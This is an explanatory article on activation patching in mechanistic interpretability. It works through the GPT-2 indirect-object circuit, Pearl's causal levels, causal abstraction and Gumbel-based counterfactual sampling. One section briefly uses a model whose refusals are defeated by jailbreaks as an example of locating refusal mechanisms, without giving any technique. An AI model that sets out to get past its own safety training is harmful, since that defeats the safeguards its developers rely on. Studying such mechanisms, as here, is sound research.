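# Does activation patching show what a model would have done?

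## Activation patching and three questions about what a model would have done

Activation patching is a technique for studying how a neural network arrives at its output. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one of the values it computes along the way, lets the computation continue, and measures how much the output changes. These internal values, usually long vectors of numbers, are called activations. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list other names for it, including interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

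Researchers often describe patching results as claims about what would have happened, such as "without this part of the network, the model would have answered differently" or "this part causes the model to deceive." These claims can mean several things, and which meaning an experiment supports depends on exactly what the experimenter did. This section therefore starts with how patching works.

### How a transformer computes

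Most patching work is done on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

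The model represents each token as a vector while it turns text into scores. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position, and every layer then adds something to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

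Two kinds of parts write to this stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens (it "attends" to those with high weights), takes information from their residual streams, transforms it and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Separate sets of learned matrices determine where the head attends and what it copies. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately, passing its vector through a layer of artificial neurons and adding the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits.

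GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It is tiny by current standards, and researchers understand its internals unusually well.

This design makes patching easy to do but somewhat harder to interpret. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace the term that one head contributed. The same goes for an MLP layer, a single neuron or a direction in activation space, and any part that an experimenter can change separately like this counts as a component. But every later component takes its input from the altered sum, so changing one head also changes the input to everything downstream. The weights stay fixed and the same prompt gives the same logits each time, so any difference in the output comes from the patch.

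### A task with two names

The example that will run through the following pages comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The sensible next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject, so the task is called indirect object identification. A convenient measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such prompts from 15 sentence templates and found an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49% because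 other words can also follow "gave a drink to".

Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it counts a prompt as solved only if the right name scores higher than every other token, not just the other name.

A model could solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the attention heads carry out something close to this. Such a subset of components, together with the connections among them, is called a circuit. The heads fall into seven groups ("S" stands for the subject, here John).

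| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last position, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
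| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are out of action |

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers intact in this test, and the circuit depends on them. With all the MLP layers after the first disabled, the logit difference falls to −1.1, which means the wrong name gets the higher logit. So the 26 heads explain how information about names moves through the model, but they rely on a good deal of other computation.

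### One patch, step by step

A patching experiment begins with two prompts. The clean prompt, here the sentence above, produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version that does not. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) corrupts this sentence by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", so that it ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the sensible next word becomes "John".

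The two prompts are nearly identical so that the patch carries over only a specific difference, in this case which of the two names occurs twice. Both prompts are in English, concern a store, and call for a name next. The model's computations about these shared features are much the same in both runs, so a patch will not disturb them. Another corruption would isolate something else. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the order of the names while keeping the same subject tracks the identity of the indirect object separately from its position, and that replacing all the names with unrelated ones picks up a much wider range of information.

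Then come three runs. The logits below are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

1. *Clean run.* The model processes the clean prompt and gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 11. The logit difference is 4. The experimenter saves the activations.
2. *Corrupted run.* The model processes the corrupted prompt and gives "Mary" 11 and "John" 14. The experimenter keeps computing Mary minus John, so the logit difference is now −3.
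3. *Patched run.* The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches one chosen S-inhibition head, the experimenter overwrites that head's output with the one from the clean run. Everything before this point is as it was in the corrupted run. Everything after it works from a residual stream in which a single term comes from the other sentence. The model now gives "Mary" 12 and "John" 13.6, a logit difference of −1.6.

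The patch raised the logit difference by 1.4, from −3 to −1.6. Fully restoring the clean result would have raised it by 7. Zhang and Nanda divide 1.4 by 7 to get a score of 0.2, where 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

The score of 0.2 means that giving this head its clean output in the corrupted run moves the logit difference a fifth of the way back to its clean value. The patched model still prefers "John", so restoring this head does not change the answer. It would also be a stretch to attribute a fifth of the model's behavior to this head. The scores of different heads need not add up to 1, because the effect of one head's output depends on how later heads process it.

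In practice, researchers patch many heads on many prompts. Zhang and Nanda patch every head in turn, average each head's effect over 500 prompts, and count a head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean. Most published patching results are averages of this kind. The logit difference is a popular measure because it doesn't change when a component raises the logits of both names equally, so it tracks the model's preference between Mary and John rather than whether the model predicts a name at all.

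The worked example is one variant of the technique among several:

- **Denoising** runs the corrupted prompt with one component at its clean value, as above.
- **Noising** runs the clean prompt with one component at its corrupted value.
- **Zero ablation** replaces a component's activation with zeros.
- **Mean ablation** replaces it with its average over some set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** replaces it with its value from another prompt. If that prompt is the matching corrupted one, this is the same thing as noising.

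The last three are all called ablation. Researchers use them to remove what a component contributes, whereas they use denoising to try to restore a behaviour.

### Pearl's three levels

Much of the argument about patching uses the vocabulary of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a good part of the modern theory of causal inference. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual.

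Association concerns how probable $y$ is given that one has observed $x$, written $P(y \mid x)$. Pearl's example is a doctor inferring a disease from a symptom. In the two-names task, Wang and colleagues found across 500 samples that the more a name mover head attends to a name, the more strongly its output favours that name (correlation above 0.81). They measured this without changing anything in the network.

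Intervention concerns what happens when somebody acts, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, where "do" means that the experimenter set the value of $x$ instead of waiting for it to occur. An everyday example is whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. In a language model, the experimenter can knock out a component. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads by replacing their outputs with averages, the mean logit difference fell by 5%. An interventional claim is a statement of this kind about how outputs change when a component takes a given value, usually on average over a set of prompts.

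A counterfactual claim answers a question about one particular case that has already happened. For example, I took an aspirin and my headache went away. Would it have gone away without the aspirin? Pearl writes this as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that $x'$ and $y'$ in fact occurred. In the task, the case is a single run in which the model answered "Mary" and head 9.9 (the name mover numbered 9 in layer 9) gave a certain output. The counterfactual question is whether the model would have answered "Mary" on that same prompt if head 9.9 had given a different output.

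Pearl's main point is that the levels work in one direction only. A model that can be used to answer counterfactual questions can also be used to answer the other two kinds, but experimental averages do not settle what would have happened in an individual case. If a drug trial finds no average effect, the drug may have done nothing for anybody, or it may have helped half the patients and harmed the other half. The averages look the same either way, and researchers cannot go back and withhold the drug from a patient who has already taken it to see what would have happened.

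With a neural network, an experimenter can apparently run the same prompt again with the same weights and change one thing. Researchers disagree about whether this lifts patching to the counterfactual level. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place ordinary patching at the level of intervention, and illustrate this with a patch to a name mover head, 9.6, in this same task. The border between the two levels is also disputed. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and Pearl's reply that the levels still differ strongly in a technical sense.

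### Three questions behind one phrase

Suppose that everyone agreed on Pearl's levels. The phrase "what the model would have done" would still be ambiguous, because it leaves open what one is to imagine as different. At least three questions hide in it:

- The **set-value question**: what would this run have output if one activation had taken a stated value?
- The **removal question**: what would this run have output if a component had not made its contribution?
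- The **changed-situation question**: what would the model have done if the prompt or the circumstances had been different, with every activation following naturally from that?

These three labels are specific to this reference. The closest published equivalent is probably a table by Joshi and colleagues, which separates counterfactuals about the input from counterfactuals about activations. However, the table puts "absent" and "altered" features under one heading, and the four S-inhibition heads show why it is useful to distinguish them.

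**Setting a value.** In an ordinary run, the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which name to avoid. (That is shorthand: the heads' outputs affect where the name movers attend.) Wang and colleagues worked out that these outputs carry two signals. A token signal depends on which name is the repeated one, and a position signal depends on where that name first occurred. To measure each signal separately, they built sets of prompts in which one or both differed from the original, ran the model on the original prompts, and patched in the outputs of all four heads from the altered ones. These are the average logit differences that resulted:

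| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The top-left figure is the baseline, with nothing altered. All the other entries use the same heads and original prompts, yet the results range from a fairly comfortable preference for "Mary" to a preference for "John" almost as strong as the baseline preference for "Mary". The position signal accounts for more of the change. None of these numbers is *the* effect of the S-inhibition heads, because a set-value question has no answer until the value is specified.

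The numbers are also averages, while the question is about a single run. An average of −3.16 suggests that the answer flips on most prompts, but it may not flip on a particular one, though the experimenter could check.

**Removing a contribution.** This question still requires a stated value, because the later layers will receive some number in place of the component's contribution. Wang and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary choice, because later components may depend on the average activation as a constant background. They used mean ablation instead, taking the averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These averages keep the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but not which name it is or that any name occurs twice.

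In the isolated circuit, where Wang and colleagues also ablated the heads outside it, ablating all four S-inhibition heads in this way reduces the logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.24. That makes "Mary" only about 1.3 times as probable as "John", though the full model might give a different result.

That result contrasts with the −3.16 in the table. Inverted signals give the name movers false information, so they copy the wrong name. Ablation gives them no information about which name to avoid, and the preference almost disappears. If a paper cited the patch with inverted signals as evidence that "without the S-inhibition heads, the model would have answered John", it would be answering a set-value question but describing the result as the effect of a removal.

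The three name mover heads write the correct name to the output, but knocking out all of them reduces the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over their role. The claim "without the name movers, the model would have answered differently" is therefore false on average if it is about the final answer, though it is a good hint about which heads normally deliver that answer. A reader can't tell which of these the writer meant.

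**Changing the situation.** We can find out what the model would have done if Mary had been the one giving the drink by writing the prompt that way and running it, without patching. The new prompt belongs to the same family with the roles exchanged, so the average logit difference, still counted as Mary minus John, should be about −3.56. The patch with both signals inverted gave −3.16, so on this measure the four S-inhibition heads account for most of the difference between the two situations. A set-value answer and a changed-situation answer are unlikely to get much closer than this, because the patch took its values from prompts with the roles exchanged in exactly this way.

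Other situations have no such counterpart. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts with an extra sentence before the final clause, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occur twice. The average logit difference dropped to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John left performance slightly better than before, at 3.64. Wang and colleagues came up with these prompts because they understood that the circuit relies on spotting duplicates. But the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which none of the prompts in the original analysis could have shown. The patching results suggested where to look for a failure, but Wang and colleagues had to run the model on new prompts to find out how bad it was.

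Patching also differs from changing the situation because it changes one activation and leaves its neighbours as they were. When the prompt changes, all the activations change together, in a way determined by the network's weights. A patch can therefore put the network into a combination of states that no prompt would produce. This may not matter to somebody who wants to know how a component's output feeds into the later layers. But a developer who hears that a component "causes deception" most likely wants to know how the model will behave in changed situations, with other users and other tasks.

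## The view that a patched run is the counterfactual

On the most ambitious reading, a patching experiment shows what one particular run would have output, with nothing left to infer. The main argument for this reading is that researchers can write down a model's equations and rerun it with a change, which scientists in many other fields can't do with what they study. A doctor can't write down the equations that govern a patient's body or rerun last week without the drug, and economists have the same trouble with past recessions.

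Neither obstacle applies to a neural network. Its equations are sitting on a disk, and anyone who has them and the prompt can repeat the run. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, contrast networks with weather, brains and economies on exactly this point, since researchers can measure and change every internal value of a network with perfect precision. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from an old thought experiment in which scientists can record and alter anything in a brain while it works. People who study artificial networks really are in that position, they point out, and only computing costs limit them. (This is slightly idealised. Parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order from one run to the next and change the last decimals, but that rarely matters unless two tokens are almost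 tied.)

### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl defines a counterfactual by three steps carried out on a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and from background factors that the model does not explain. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) restates this definition for language models. The first step, abduction, uses what actually happened to infer the background factors, or at least a probability distribution over them. The second, action, replaces the equation for the variable in question. The third, prediction, computes the outcome from the changed equations and the inferred background factors.

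A network with three nodes is enough to see this at work. Let $X$ be the input, $H$ a hidden node and $Y$ the output, with

$$H = \max(0,\; X - 1), \qquad Y = 3H - X.$$

Running the network on $X = 2$ gave $H = 1$ and $Y = 1$. What would $Y$ have been if $H$ had been 0?

1. *Abduction.* The only background factor is the input, and the log says that it was 2.
2. *Action.* Cross out the equation for $H$ and write $H = 0$.
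3. *Prediction.* Compute $Y = 3 \times 0 - 2 = -2$.

The last two steps make up a patch. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define a "hard intervention" as replacing a variable's function with a constant, which is what an experimenter does when overwriting an activation.

Abduction is easy here only because we can look up the input in the log, just as someone who has saved a prompt can look it up. Suppose we had no log and knew only that the output was 1. The input could have been $X = 2$ or $X = -1$, since $X = -1$ gives $H = 0$ and again $Y = 1$. If it was 2, setting $H$ to 0 would have changed the output to −2. If it was −1, $H$ was already 0, so nothing would have changed. We could only give each answer a probability, based on how common the two inputs are. The doctor is even worse off, because she doesn't know the equations either.

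The same is true of the earlier question about name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small. The prompt and the weights fix everything in the original run, so the patched run follows the three steps exactly. It is hard to see which step is missing here, though some researchers object that patching only intervenes. The experimenter also has a separate result for every prompt, so averages don't have to hide opposite effects, as they can in a drug trial.

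### From activations to a program

So far this yields facts about vectors. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts don't help anybody understand it. People want to say something like "if the model had taken the second pair to be equal, it would have answered differently". Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network's activations support such a claim.

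The standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious program checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then whether those two results agree. Correct answers alone can't establish whether a given network works like this program, because many different programs give the same answers.

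To find out, a researcher proposes an *alignment*, which assigns part of the network to each variable of the program and translates the activations there into values of that variable. The researcher then tests the alignment with an *interchange intervention*, which applies the kind of patch described in the previous section to both the network and the program. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example with the base input pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". A second input, called the source, is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, and its second pair does match. In the program, we copy the value "second pair matches" from the source run to the base run, and the answer becomes "true". In the network, we copy the activations that the alignment assigns to this variable and check whether the network's answer also becomes "true".

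*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the program give the same output. If base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure is just ordinary accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand so that each half of its first hidden layer handles one pair. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 with two sources. Their code checks the swaps, and the network and the program agree on all of them.

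Networks that learn the task from data can be harder to match to the program. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier work on a trained network in which no grouping of individual neurons matched the program. Rotating the activation space produced a match, so the parts to be swapped were directions instead of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent, training it until swapping along the chosen directions changes the network's answer as the program predicts.

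A perfect score is supposed to establish that the program is a causal abstraction of the network over the interventions tested, meaning that the two match both in what did happen and in what would have happened under each swap. A lower score makes the program an approximation. In either case, people can use the program's counterfactuals, which they can understand, in place of counterfactuals about thousands of numbers. This is much more valuable than a fact about one vector, and it depends on the alignment.

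### A map that fits any program

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. They proved that if any reversible map between activations and program variables is allowed, every program that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few further conditions:

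- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always leave different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the program's steps in order.

The proof relies on the fact that different inputs leave different activations, so a hidden layer contains enough information to identify the whole input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore determine which inputs went into a swap, look up the program's output for them, and send the network to an activation that produces this output. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. This means the map, rather than the network, does the program's computation.

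The experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they show that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object task and Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and with snapshots from throughout training. Their program has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, much like the position signal that Wang and colleagues found in the S-inhibition heads. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn the task. A non-linear map nevertheless aligned the program with models of every size, and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The largest model begins to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every step, including the first.

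One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. On the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. But they admit that they can't support the intuition behind it with an argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the hypothesis. Trained searches can also find routes that a network doesn't normally use. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues decline to build linearity into the theory because some networks may store information in other ways.

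Geiger, Harding and Icard go further and accept the theorem. They say a network implements, in a minimal sense, every program the theorem allows, since with the right map one can control the network as if it ran that program. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. But on Geiger, Harding and Icard's view, few of these implementations *explain* anything, because an explanation should also let us predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody used to find the map. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we expect her to manage pairs of arrows too. A map unrelated to how the network works gives us no similar reason to expect the program to match the network on new inputs.

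There is some evidence for this. When Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, accuracy was low. But the same maps generalised to new prompts from the training distribution, so holding back a few prompts is not a sufficient check. The test set has to differ in a way that matters, as new names do. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that the maps were strikingly hard to learn, but this is true of only one of the programs Sutter and colleagues tried, in which the internal variable is a copy of the first object. Accuracy for that program stayed near 50%. Good maps for the other programs were fairly easy to learn.

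I think the second reply is better, but it weakens the view that a patched run is the counterfactual. Every swap on a random Pythia model yields a true statement of the form "with these activations, this network outputs this name", and these statements are as exact as those about the toy network. The error lies in translating them into claims that begin "if the model had represented Mary as the giver". On this reply, a translation is good if it succeeds on new inputs, and no single patched run can show that.

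### When the model samples its answer

So far the output has been a set of logits, which the prompt and weights determine. A chatbot usually then picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Whether it would have said "John" then also depends on the random draw, a background factor that the prompt doesn't reveal. This factor disappears only if the model always picks the most probable token.

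*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To find out what it would have added if it had picked purple, we have to change the word and let the model continue with the same random draws. With fresh draws, we couldn't tell whether a change in the text came from the new colour or the new draws. Keeping the draws the same requires an equation for how they lead to a token.

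The *Gumbel-max trick* supplies one. For every token $t$ in the vocabulary, draw an independent noise value $g_t$ from the Gumbel distribution, for instance by drawing $u_t$ evenly between 0 and 1 and computing $g_t = -\ln(-\ln u_t)$. Then choose the token with the largest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_t \,(\text{logit}_t + g_t).$$

Each token is chosen with exactly its softmax probability, so this is a valid way to sample from a language model. All the randomness is in the noise values, and once they are fixed, the logits determine the token.

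Here is an example with invented numbers, ignoring all tokens except the two names. Before a patch, "Mary" has a logit of 12 and "John" 11, so the model picks "Mary" with a probability of 73%. A noising patch changes the logits to 11.2 and 11.8, and the probability of "Mary" drops to 35%. Consider two runs that both originally gave "Mary":

| Run | Noise for Mary, John | Totals before the patch | Totals after the patch |
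|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5 | 12.3, 11.5: "Mary" | 11.5, 12.3: "John" |
| B | 1.9, 0.2 | 13.9, 11.2: "Mary" | 13.1, 12.0: "Mary" |

The prompt, the patch and the original answer are the same in both runs, but the patch changes the answer only in run A. If we have the noise values, we can say what each run would have output, and abduction again means looking them up. Chatzi and colleagues do this efficiently by storing the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerating the noise from it. They tried it on a story about a Captain Lyra, whom they renamed Maeve. With fresh noise, the plot changed after a few words. When they reused the original noise and changed only the name, the first sentences stayed almost the same until the captain reached her island, where Lyra found gold and Maeve wished for her lost love.

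Without the noise values, we have to infer what we can about them from the output, a step called abduction. Any noise that gives "Mary" after this patch would also have given "Mary" before it, because the patch only moved the logits in John's favour. So among runs that originally gave "Mary", the proportion that would still do so is 0.354 / 0.731, or 48%. Fresh noise would give "Mary" only 35% of the time. The figures differ because the counterfactual, Pearl's third level, uses the original "Mary" as evidence about the run's noise, while the intervention, his second level, does not. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this adjustment always favours the token that the model actually chose.

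Ravfogel and colleagues do this for whole texts. At each position they draw a winning total for the observed token, draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the logits to recover noise values that could have produced the text. They then use this noise to sample from an altered model. In one experiment they edited the weights of GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, and used the recovered noise to regenerate 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. About 55% now mentioned Rome and 45% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from student writing in a similar way, and uses it to control how closely the new text resembles the original.

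### Equal probabilities, different counterfactuals

The Gumbel-max trick is one way to sample a token. Another is to lay the tokens end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, then draw a random number in that interval and pick the token where it falls. Suppose the sampler puts the more probable name first. Before the patch, "Mary" covers 0 to 0.73. After it, "John" covers 0 to 0.65 and "Mary" covers 0.65 to 1. A run that gave "Mary" before the patch must have drawn a number below 0.73, so with the same number it gives "Mary" again only if that number was between 0.65 and 0.73. This is true of 12% of such runs, compared with 48% under Gumbel-max.

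Both samplers pick "Mary" 73% of the time before the patch and 35% after it. No one could distinguish them from sampled text, with or without the patch, but they imply different answers about what an individual run would have output. Ravfogel and colleagues note that, in general, two causal models can match in every interventional distribution and still imply different counterfactuals.

One argument for preferring Gumbel-max is its counterfactual stability, which roughly means that a change can't replace the chosen token with another unless it improves the other token's odds relative to the chosen one. If a model picked A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it would also have picked A at 0.7 and 0.3. Ravfogel and colleagues add an argument from the theory of choice. If each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from a common distribution, and the highest total wins, then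 with more than two options only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. But they grant that one need not model the choice this way, and other mechanisms are stable as well. Chatzi and colleagues cite work arguing that whether stability is desirable depends on the application.

This debate seems mostly irrelevant for a deployed model, because what the run would have output depends on how the sampler's code uses its random numbers. Anyone who logs that code and the generator's state can replay the run exactly. If only the text remains, the choice of mechanism becomes an assumption, and a claim about which token the model "would have" chosen should name the sampler it assumes.

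With the prompt, weights, sampler and random state recorded, a patched run exactly answers the set-value question for that run. The experimenter can set any activation to any value, including values that no input would produce. The toy network shows how far this answer can be from the answer to the changed-situation question. Setting $H$ to 0 in the run with $X = 2$ gives an output of −2, which correctly answers the set-value question. But without patching, the network's lowest output is −1, at $X = 1$, so no input would make it output −2.

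## The view that patching supports only claims about interventions

Joshi and colleagues accept patching as an experiment but object to how researchers word the results. On their account, a patch shows how an edit to the network affects some measure of its behaviour over a set of prompts. A claim such as "the model would not have answered this without that head" needs a different kind of evidence, which most papers that make such claims don't provide.

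### What the evidence leaves open

They first demand that researchers name the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if somebody could compute it exactly. "What does this head do?" has no estimand, so researchers would need to ask a question that has one, such as "How far does the average logit difference fall on these 500 prompts if the head outputs zero?"

The second demand is to work out which hypotheses the available experiments can't distinguish. A set of such hypotheses is an *equivalence class*. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal which one it is, but a magnet will. An estimand is *identifiable* if the evidence fixes its value, even if several hypotheses remain possible.

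Suppose a researcher finds a direction in activation space that separates honest answers from lies, but all the honest answers in the sample are formal and all the lies are casual. The hypotheses that the direction tracks honesty and that it tracks formality then belong to the same equivalence class. The researcher can identify how well the direction separates the two sets of answers, because both hypotheses imply the same number, but can't identify what the model would do if only its honesty changed. Adding formal lies and casual truths to the sample would help distinguish the two hypotheses.

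Joshi and colleagues combine these demands with Pearl's three levels and the rule that evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. The Gumbel-max and interval samplers show why this rule holds for the step from interventions to counterfactuals, since no intervention can distinguish the two samplers, yet they imply different counterfactual outcomes for individual runs.

### Refusal and the Eiffel Tower

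Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests, except when somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around its safety training.

| Level | Question | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
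| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | On this run, that change would have caused a refusal | The same change would work on other prompts |

An appendix works through a counterfactual in more detail, using a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". Joshi and colleagues ask what the model would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been the ones it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They apply the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Abduction here means asking what else about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris".

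They argue that standard patching performs only the middle step, overwriting layer 5. The other two steps require a structural model, a set of equations for how the underlying variables depend on one another, which patching doesn't provide. They conclude that most interpretability claims described as "counterfactual" are interventional.

The difference between sufficient and necessary components raises a similar problem. Suppose that patching a set of components $S$ changes a behaviour, and that the researcher then calls $S$ *the* mechanism. The experiment has established that

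$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid do(h_S := \tilde{h}_S),\, x)\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $h_S$ stands for the activations of $S$ and $\tilde{h}_S$ for their replacements. In words, overwriting $S$ is enough to shift the output on average over prompts. Other components might produce the same shift, and the behaviour might survive without $S$. For necessity, Joshi and colleagues want to know whether

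$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0),$$

that is, whether zeroing $S$ on a particular input $x_0$ would have changed the output.

"Sufficient" means rather little in the first formula, because a patch can shift the average output by damaging something that many behaviours rely on. Similarly, cutting the power is sufficient to stop a lift, but the power supply doesn't determine which floor the lift goes to.

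### How often papers claim more than they measured

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how common the mismatch is. They assigned a level to each claim's method and a level to its wording. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information off activations, counted as level 1 (association), while patching and ablation counted as level 2 (intervention). For wording, "correlates with" was level 1, "causally affects" was level 2, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" were level 3. A claim had a gap if its wording was at a higher level than its method.

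Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, was the main annotator. People defined the levels, reviewed worked examples and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then classified all 186 claims independently.

Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). Most gaps were of one level, typically a patching result that the paper described as "the circuit". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so a lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

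The figure depends a good deal on who or what does the coding. Among the seven models, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 itself gave 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the tools and human oversight of the first round. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method, 0.56 for the level of the wording, which is just below their threshold of 0.6, and only 0.11 for the annotators' confidence in their own judgements. The main annotator was less confident about claims with larger gaps, but because agreement on confidence was so weak, this pattern may reflect how one model uses a five-point scale.

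The treatment of "encodes" is a more basic difficulty, because many researchers use the word to mean only that something can be decoded from the activations. The codebook puts it at level 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. By the checklist's standard, some of the gaps would disappear. When Joshi and colleagues recoded 12 claims whose gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the total fell to 47%. They say the study measures how readers could misread a claim, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Read that way, "about half" seems a fair summary.

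Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for something else: whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would support a causal claim. They list three for activation patching:

- **Circuit completeness:** the components under study account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch doesn't switch on parallel circuits that are normally dormant.
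- **Metric sufficiency:** the chosen measure of behaviour reflects the causal property of interest.

They follow the example of econometrics, where researchers who claim that a policy had some effect must say what would have to be true for their data to show it. They want interpretability papers to state such assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one and explain what changes if it fails.

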